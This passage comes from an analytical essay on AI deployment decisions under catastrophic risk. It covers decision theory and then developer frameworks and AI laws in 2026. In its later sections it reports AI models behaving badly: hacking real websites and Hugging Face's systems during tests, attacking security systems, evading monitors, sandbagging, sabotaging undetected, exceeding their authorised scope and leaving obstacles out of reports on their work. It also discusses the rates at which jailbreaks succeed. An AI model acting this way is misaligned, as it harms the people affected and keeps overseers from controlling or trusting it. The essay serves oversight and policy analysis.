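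4. As consumption approaches zero, an extra unit of it becomes so valuable that its value grows faster than the probability shrinks.

The amount people should give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is then infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem. He also thought the theorem made a separate rule about ambiguity aversion unnecessary, because expected utility already penalises this kind of ignorance heavily.

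To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, based on what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If that amount is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's level; if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The answer depends heavily on how much people would pay, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs special conditions. In his simplified version, α measures how sharply people dislike low consumption, and the probability density of very low consumption c shrinks in proportion to cᵏ as c approaches zero. Expected utility is finite if

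$$\alpha < k + 2.$$

For example, the sum is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, even though the tail is fat, but infinite when k is 1 and α is 3.5. The infinite case also has absurd consequences, because people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a strike was 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus adds that the theorem contains no policy. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the decision.

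Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examined these objections and others. When he added a policy to the model, the infinities could return, because spending may not thin the tail enough. He found that only the objection to the utility function held up, since a different function gives finite answers even with fat tails. Yet society's loss can still be infinite when every individual's loss is finite, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. Millner concluded that the central question is how a society should value a catastrophe, which cannot be settled mathematically.

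This matters for AI even when the losses are finite. In the worked example, raising the loss from the catastrophe from 100 to 125 eliminates the expected gain from deployment. At 1,000, deployment only breaks even at the most favourable end of the range. Few people could confidently say that the end of civilisation is 100 rather than 125 times as bad as a given benefit is good. The theorem also does not automatically favour holding back, because if humanity faces unlimited losses without the AI too, both options have an infinite expected loss and the theorem cannot rank them.

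### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision made under uncertainty has a hidden downside, because it removes the chance to use what people learn later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that a developer can clear for farming but cannot restore. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if its ecological value turns out to be high and 60 if low. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. If high and low are equally likely, a promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, compared with 230 for waiting to learn its ecological value and clearing it only if that value is low.

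This result holds without any extra aversion to risk, but only if waiting could provide information that would change the decision. In the AI example, a study that showed only whether p was above or below 0.8% would be worth 0.075, most of the value of perfect information. A study that showed only whether p was above or below 0.3% would be worth nothing, because the average net value would be positive either way and the developer would deploy whatever the study found.

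Waiting also reduces the benefit. Suppose the benefit of 1 comes evenly over ten years, after which the system is obsolete, and the chance of catastrophe does not depend on the launch date. Learning p after a one-year delay would raise the expected value from 0.20 to 0.23, but learning it after two years would lower the expected value to 0.18. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that, for a choice between full development and none, the option value can't exceed the value of the information, so an argument for a long delay needs a plausible account of what people will learn during it.

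Deploying and delaying may both cause irreversible losses. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming that has already happened can't be prevented. Deploying AI could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, while patients who die waiting for a cure cannot benefit from it later. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine whether to deploy, but it strengthens the case for delay when the loss from deploying would be much larger than the loss from waiting, as it would be for extinction.

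### What a staged release can reveal

A staged release is a compromise between deploying and waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Some side effects appear only after enough use and enough time. In the paper's model, a company may know more than its regulator, gain more from success and suffer less from failure.

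They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how fast the company can scale up, and the cap changes as evidence arrives. The company may go slower without penalty. Because scaling up is irreversible, a company that privately sees warning signs can stay below the cap to avoid committing to a larger scale, which also helps society. If there are only finitely many levels of scale, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. The regulator needs enough power to enforce the cap.

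The model assumes that harm rises smoothly from zero as the technology spreads. This assumption fits fraud or bad medical advice, where a small release does a small amount of damage, but it fits much less well where one stolen copy of an AI model, or one successful pathogen, could cause harm on a large scale.

A limited release also has to produce warnings, because the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety. Even a full deployment would avoid a catastrophe 98.5% of the time if p were 1.5%, and 99.9% of the time if p were 0.1%. Suppose a dangerous system would cause an average of 15 minor incidents in full deployment and a safer one would cause 1. In a release a tenth as large, the dangerous system has a 44% chance of causing at least two incidents, compared with 0.5% for the safer one. If an assessor thought a system equally likely to be either type, two or more incidents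 would raise the probability that it was the dangerous one from 50% to about 99%. No incidents would lower it to 20%.

Small releases can therefore provide a lot of information about catastrophic risk, provided that minor incidents and catastrophes share causes and that someone notices the incidents. For AI, nobody has measured the ratio of minor incidents to catastrophes. A release to a thousand vetted companies may show how often an agent deletes the wrong files, but not what happens when millions of agents interact. It provides little evidence about misuse by criminals if the vetting kept them out, and it may miss harms that take years to appear. A model that behaves well until it has more power would cause no incidents before the last stage of release.

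Safety evidence about one AI system may not apply to the next. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that a pilot is worthwhile when its lessons still apply after the company changes AI models. Safety evidence is likewise worth gathering when it still applies to the next model, and developers now replace their models every few months.

The value of a staged release also falls if much of the danger comes in the first stage. The table assumes that the first stage reveals p exactly, takes no time and brings no benefit of its own.

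| Share of the total risk that arises in the first stage | Expected value of a staged release |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| A third or more | 0.20, the same as deploying at once |

If a third of the risk arises in the first stage, the remaining expected harm is at most 1, which is no more than the benefit of continuing, so no finding would justify stopping. Almost all the risk may arise on the first day for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it. The first-stage share could be small for a model that runs only on guarded servers with a few customers, unless someone steals the model or it escapes.

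### Who has to prove what

Evidence about advanced AI is so limited that deployment decisions often depend on who must supply it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement drew over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

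The demand puts the burden of proof on developers. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reports the main objections in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, was especially troubled by a ban "until proven safe", because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. If people can learn how to make superintelligence safe only by doing such research, the ban would prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. A reader commenting on the post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions in advance.

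Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He reads the statement as asking for the risk to fall to an acceptable level, because not building superintelligence has large costs too. But the statement asks for consensus, which a minority of scientists could prevent by disagreeing, even if the average estimate of the risk is low.

On the opposite view, anyone who wants a ban should have to show that the technology is dangerous. This protects useful technologies from vague fears. Sunstein points out that genetically modified crops and nuclear power were once standard examples of where to apply maximin, but now look badly out of date as examples. But the approach works only if evidence of danger arrives before the disaster. In a similar argument about climate change, Weitzman put the burden of proof on economists who left extreme outcomes out of their calculations. Nordhaus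 replied that the assumptions of Weitzman's theorem were too strong to justify such a broad claim.

The costs of each error suggest a more precise answer. Suppose the only two possibilities are that the system is dangerous, with p at 1.5%, or fairly safe, with p at 0.1%. The expected losses from getting it wrong are:

| Cost of the catastrophe | Deploying a dangerous system | Banning a fairly safe one | Deploy if the credence in danger is below |
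|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 500 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7% |

In the top row, those who want a ban need fairly strong evidence. In the bottom row, the developer has to be at least 93% sure that the system is the safer kind. The burden of proof depends on the stakes, so someone can consistently demand evidence of danger before banning a chatbot and evidence of safety before allowing a superintelligence.

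The threshold also depends on how long the ban lasts. If a one-year ban would settle the question at a tenth of the cost of a permanent one, the 64% in the top row falls to 15%. Justifying a temporary ban therefore takes much less evidence than justifying a permanent one. But if nobody learns anything during the year, the same argument will support another year, and after ten years the temporary ban will have cost as much as a permanent one. The statement sets no deadline and doesn't specify what research should continue during the ban.

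Enforcement also has drawbacks. As Mowshowitz understands Ball's position, stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Another respondent answered that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power like this. If a ban restrained only the most careful developers, it would have the same weakness as one company pausing alone.

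## How developers and laws judge residual risk in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also make most of the decisions about releasing them. They choose how much residual risk is acceptable, collect the evidence and judge whether that evidence is good enough. Laws in Europe and the United States now require the largest developers to explain how they do this, but the EU, California and New York have not set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk from AI.

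### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It then gives an overall assessment and a "risk-benefit determination", in which it explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

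Anthropic's policy does not set an acceptable level of risk in advance. It comes closest in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic hopes to follow but does not promise to follow if other developers don't. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Careful people could disagree about what counts as strong or significant, and Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

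An early version of Anthropic's policy was more specific, calling for a sixfold buffer when testing models against dangerous capability levels. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. That is true, but uncertainty about the right size of a safety margin is a better reason to set a generous figure than to set none.

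Anthropic's experts draft each report and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead.

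If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also publish more of its reasoning. It must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These checks are sensible because the baseline for marginal risk keeps changing. But the policy does not define "a major role", so executives who wanted to avoid a vote could present the comparison with rivals as only a supporting point.

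Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything that the company removes from the public version. They have 30 days to comment, but the company may already have made its decision by then.

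### The February cost-benefit test

The first report under the new policy, in February 2026, rated four threats:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up dangerous technology | Very low |
| People with few resources make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
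| Better-resourced groups make new kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

From these ratings, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It said that continuing this work kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things, which it grouped under giving priority to especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about AI. It judged that the benefits exceeded the risks without putting a figure on either.

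Most of these benefits come from Anthropic's place in the industry and would be much the same whichever model it released next, so this kind of argument can be used to justify every release. The report also assesses the company's activities as a whole, which can hide a release that does more harm than good. Suppose three of a company's models each bring benefits worth 10 and expected harm worth 2, while a fourth brings benefits worth 1 and expected harm worth 5. The total benefits of 31 easily exceed the total expected harm of 11, but the company should still withdraw the fourth model.

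A company that counts only the risk it adds to a world with rivals should also count only the benefits it adds to that world. If rivals would offer equally useful models anyway, much of the good that Anthropic's models do would happen without them.

A risk rated "low" can still carry large expected damage. The probabilities that Anthropic later assigned to new kinds of biological weapons imply expected damage of billions or even tens of billions of dollars a year, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of that its own models would cause. The benefits may well be larger, but a reader cannot check this from a list of beneficial activities.

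### METR's review of the February report

METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the chance of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

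Anthropic's survey of 16 people is too small to support a strong claim. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said that the model could not do the job, as many as 17% of all staff might still disagree (the upper 95% confidence limit). The survey also measures opinions about the model, which may be wrong even if everyone shares them.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. Besides the problems with the survey, METR found a gap in the reasoning, because a model might greatly speed up AI research long before it could replace every researcher, and that could be dangerous too. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

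METR nonetheless agreed with the rating because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own evaluations had found that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Ord and colleagues would want this kind of separate support for a conclusion whose main argument may be flawed. But Anthropic did not have all of this evidence when it released the model, because the lack of reports from users could become evidence only after the release.

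In response, Anthropic planned changes to the public report. METR published its original review with an updated one that accounts for the expected changes. The exchange improved the argument but did not affect the release.

### The August rating

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August 2026, although the report's claims about each kind of misalignment still led to "very low", according to Mowshowitz. The company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of those claims. This was a move in the right direction, since an upper limit on risk should rise when the evidence gets weaker, even if the best guess stays the same. But readers can't tell from a one-word rating whether the evidence or the best guess has changed.

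The evidence had become weaker. Anthropic admitted to being less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what models can do. Mowshowitz also points to a set of evaluations in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. He asks whether the company would notice misbehaviour, as its argument requires.

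Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff were already using the model heavily. Keeping a model inside the company removes the risk from outside users but does little to reduce the risk of sabotage of the company's own research, which Anthropic lists as one pathway to catastrophe. The company was not slowing its development work broadly.

Anthropic also rewrote two of its capability thresholds shortly before the report, one in May and one in July. It says the new threshold for novel weapons follows the threat more closely, and the old one for automated research had been hard to turn into a usable test. These may be real improvements, but Mowshowitz now expects any leading company to adjust or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even then, because they were agreed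 in advance to prevent decisions made in a rush to release. Koessler and colleagues had the same worry about setting risk limits after the results are in.

### OpenAI's rule for release

OpenAI sorts its most capable models into levels called High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at the Critical level must meet the same condition during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

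The judgement about acceptable risk depends entirely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Under its earlier rule, OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). After the April 2025 change, the company would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This added a marginal-risk argument to OpenAI's policy almost a year before Anthropic made one central to its own.

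OpenAI first applied the rule for Critical models to GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, it slowed the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

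A model is Critical for cyberattack if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests run by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's account into one with full control. OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after the slowdown became public.

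### The case for releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company released the model. OpenAI considers two ways Astra could do severe harm: criminals could use it, or it could act without authorisation. The company believes that its safeguards sufficiently minimise both risks. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. It at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work.

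The improvement in refusals is large, but it would not by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each of ten attempts independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and other filters may catch what the model fails to refuse. The deployment decision depends on how often an attacker gets past all the layers together and what harm follows, but OpenAI's announcement includes no estimate of either.

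In another test, OpenAI gave each model the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and watched whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Agents had done something similar in the summer, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, attacked the security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. By the rule of three, the strength of Astra's result as evidence depends on the number of tests, and the result is weak evidence if Astra recognised the setup as a trap.

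OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to avoid detection.

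In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But worse monitoring can cancel out better behaviour. For example, if a hypothetical model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor, but monitors miss 30% of cases instead of 10%, the number of missed cases rises by half. Astra's behaviour may have improved by more than its monitoring has worsened, but the warnings alone can't show this, because a model that hides its misbehaviour better will also receive fewer of them.

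OpenAI considered benefits when setting the terms of access, but did not compare their sum with the remaining risk. It planned to extend the advanced abilities to people who defend computer systems, and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Tailoring access this way is often better than giving the abilities to everyone or no one, since defenders gain most from the abilities that criminals most want. But it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable to the people whose systems an attacker might reach.

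### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The same change can thus make a model both more useful and more dangerous.

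On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants staff to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The documentation should cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past misalignment. Ideally it would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

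Asking for a safety case before training makes sense because the agents that broke into Hugging Face over the summer did so during a test. A safety case for public release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly describes protections for three stages. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment once the public has access.

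OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Like GPT-6 Astra, it reaches the Critical level for cyberattack, and it is the first model OpenAI has released that also reaches the High level for AI self-improvement. In passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant than before to attempts to bypass its safety training, so OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals.

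The developer gave the way GPT-6.1 reported its work to users as one reason for holding the model back. It did not hold back GPT-6.2, which had a weakness of the same general kind. The weakness may well have been less severe in GPT-6.2, but without a published level for either model, outsiders cannot tell what the threshold is or whether it changed.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for cancelling a release planned for October, but argues that no private company should be responsible for this choice. The objection holds even if OpenAI decided correctly. A company bears most of the cost of cancelling a release, while the public bears much of the risk of releasing it, so good decisions depend on the company continuing to act against its short-term interest.

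OpenAI has since let more outsiders examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The assessors can see source code, training data and unreleased models, so they can review much more than a finished report. They can tell the public that a safety argument is weak, but by OpenAI's description of the agreements, the company still decides whether to release a model.

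### Google DeepMind, and how the frameworks score

Google DeepMind follows a similar procedure. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company writes a safety case, and it releases the model only after an internal governance body has found the case adequate. The framework does not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

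This omission is normal in the industry. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%.

Almost none of the companies had defined a quantitative risk tolerance, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the company's models contribute to an event killing more than a thousand people. The study counts the lack of one among the most serious gaps. Companies also generally did not specify a capability level at which they would stop development, or search systematically for risks that nobody had yet identified.

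Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their practices since the study, but their policies still describe acceptable risk in words. A numerical limit would be hard to enforce, for the reasons Koessler and colleagues give, but governments and the public could object to it, which they cannot do with a phrase as vague as "sufficiently minimized". Assessors would also know how uncertain an estimate could be before it no longer supported a release.

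### What the laws leave to the developer

The EU has two sets of rules that bear on residual risk. The AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for screening job applicants or judging borrowers. A separate code of practice helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models meet their duties under the Act. In the United States, the main laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

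| Rules | Who decides what is acceptable | Whether benefits may count |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, though authorities can intervene later | Not part of the test for residual risk |
| EU code of practice | The developer, under criteria that it must justify to the EU's AI Office | Not among the listed criteria |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Left to the developer |
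| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Left to the developer |

### The residual-risk test in the EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that will use the system.

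The test of overall risk is separate, so a provider could reasonably accept the risk from each hazard and still have to reject the system because the combined risk is too high.

The Act does not define "acceptable" risk or say who judges it. In practice the provider usually does, since it checks its own compliance for most kinds of high-risk system. European standards bodies are writing standards to help with this, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the rules the standard covers. Authorities can also require a system that satisfies every rule to be changed or withdrawn if it still endangers people.

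The order of the steps resembles the one for medical devices, but Article 9(5) makes no exception for risks that the benefits outweigh. It also requires every technically feasible reduction in risk, without mentioning cost. Read literally, such a rule would require a driverless taxi company to install the $15,000 sensor that it could leave out under ALARP. A neighbouring paragraph softens the duty by calling for "an appropriate balance" in how providers apply the requirements.

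Benefits do count elsewhere in the Act. Before adding a new use to the high-risk list, the European Commission must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits. Authorities may also allow a system onto the market before its assessment is complete if there are exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. And a provider will find it hard to ignore benefits when deciding which risks are "acceptable", because that depends largely on what people get in return. The Act does not require that comparison, so the provider need not document it.

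The duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, partly because the standards were late. The duty would then apply from December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Safety margins in the EU code

The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets stricter requirements for how developers judge risk. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, the developer must define measurable risk tiers in advance. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, and may also use its tendencies, estimates of risk or "other suitable metrics". At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable,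 both individually and together, and may go ahead only if they are.

The decision has to include a safety margin, which is the feature most like a bound. The margin must allow for three sources of error:

- The model may become more dangerous after the assessment, for instance through better tools.
- The tests may have failed to bring out its full ability.
- People may get around the safeguards, or switch them off.

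Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and users of earlier models did up to 15 points better than the tests had predicted. A 15-point margin would set the limit for the next model's test score at 45%. A score of 50% would then be too high without further safeguards, although it is below the danger level. The code does not specify how large the margin should be, but it does mention the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. Taking past accuracy into account would reward developers for keeping records of their mistakes, as Strigini and colleagues wanted.

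The listed criteria do not include benefits. A developer could try to add them under "other suitable metrics", but a tier is supposed to measure a risk, and a model's usefulness does not reduce the risk that it helps a terrorist. The code is therefore closer to the view of Raman and colleagues, that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, than to Anthropic's cost-benefit test. A company subject to both would have to show that its risks are acceptable under the code before its benefits could matter.

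Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can challenge a developer's criteria as too weak. The Commission's strictness will matter more than the wording of the text, which could allow a margin of 2 points or 20.

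### California and New York

California's law applies mainly to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they review their safeguards before deciding to deploy. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. The $1 billion reference point for cyberattacks comes from the law's definition of a catastrophe. That definition establishes which risks developers should assess, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

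The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable. It also makes strong promises riskier, because a developer with a vague framework has less to violate. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

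OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties, which it says include those under the Californian law and the EU code. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own decisions. It may use different definitions of catastrophic risk and does not depend on how much computing power went into a model. Keeping the two documents separate lets the internal policy stay flexible and wider in scope than the law. It may also mean that California can enforce only the narrower document, and that OpenAI could weaken the Preparedness Framework without explaining the change to the state.

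Courts may provide another check. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A lawsuit can punish careless decisions and discourage later ones, but it works best when the company can still pay and people can still sue after the harm.

New York came closer to limiting residual risk. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Under American negligence law, they often do this by comparing the risk with the burden of precautions and the usefulness of the activity. A judge could therefore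 have considered a model's benefits, and would have made the final decision instead of the developer.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed its ban and brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had similarly vetoed a bill that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state later enacted a milder law, SB 53. A developer in either state may therefore release a model that its own published assessment describes as dangerous, as long as its framework allows the release and the assessment is honest.
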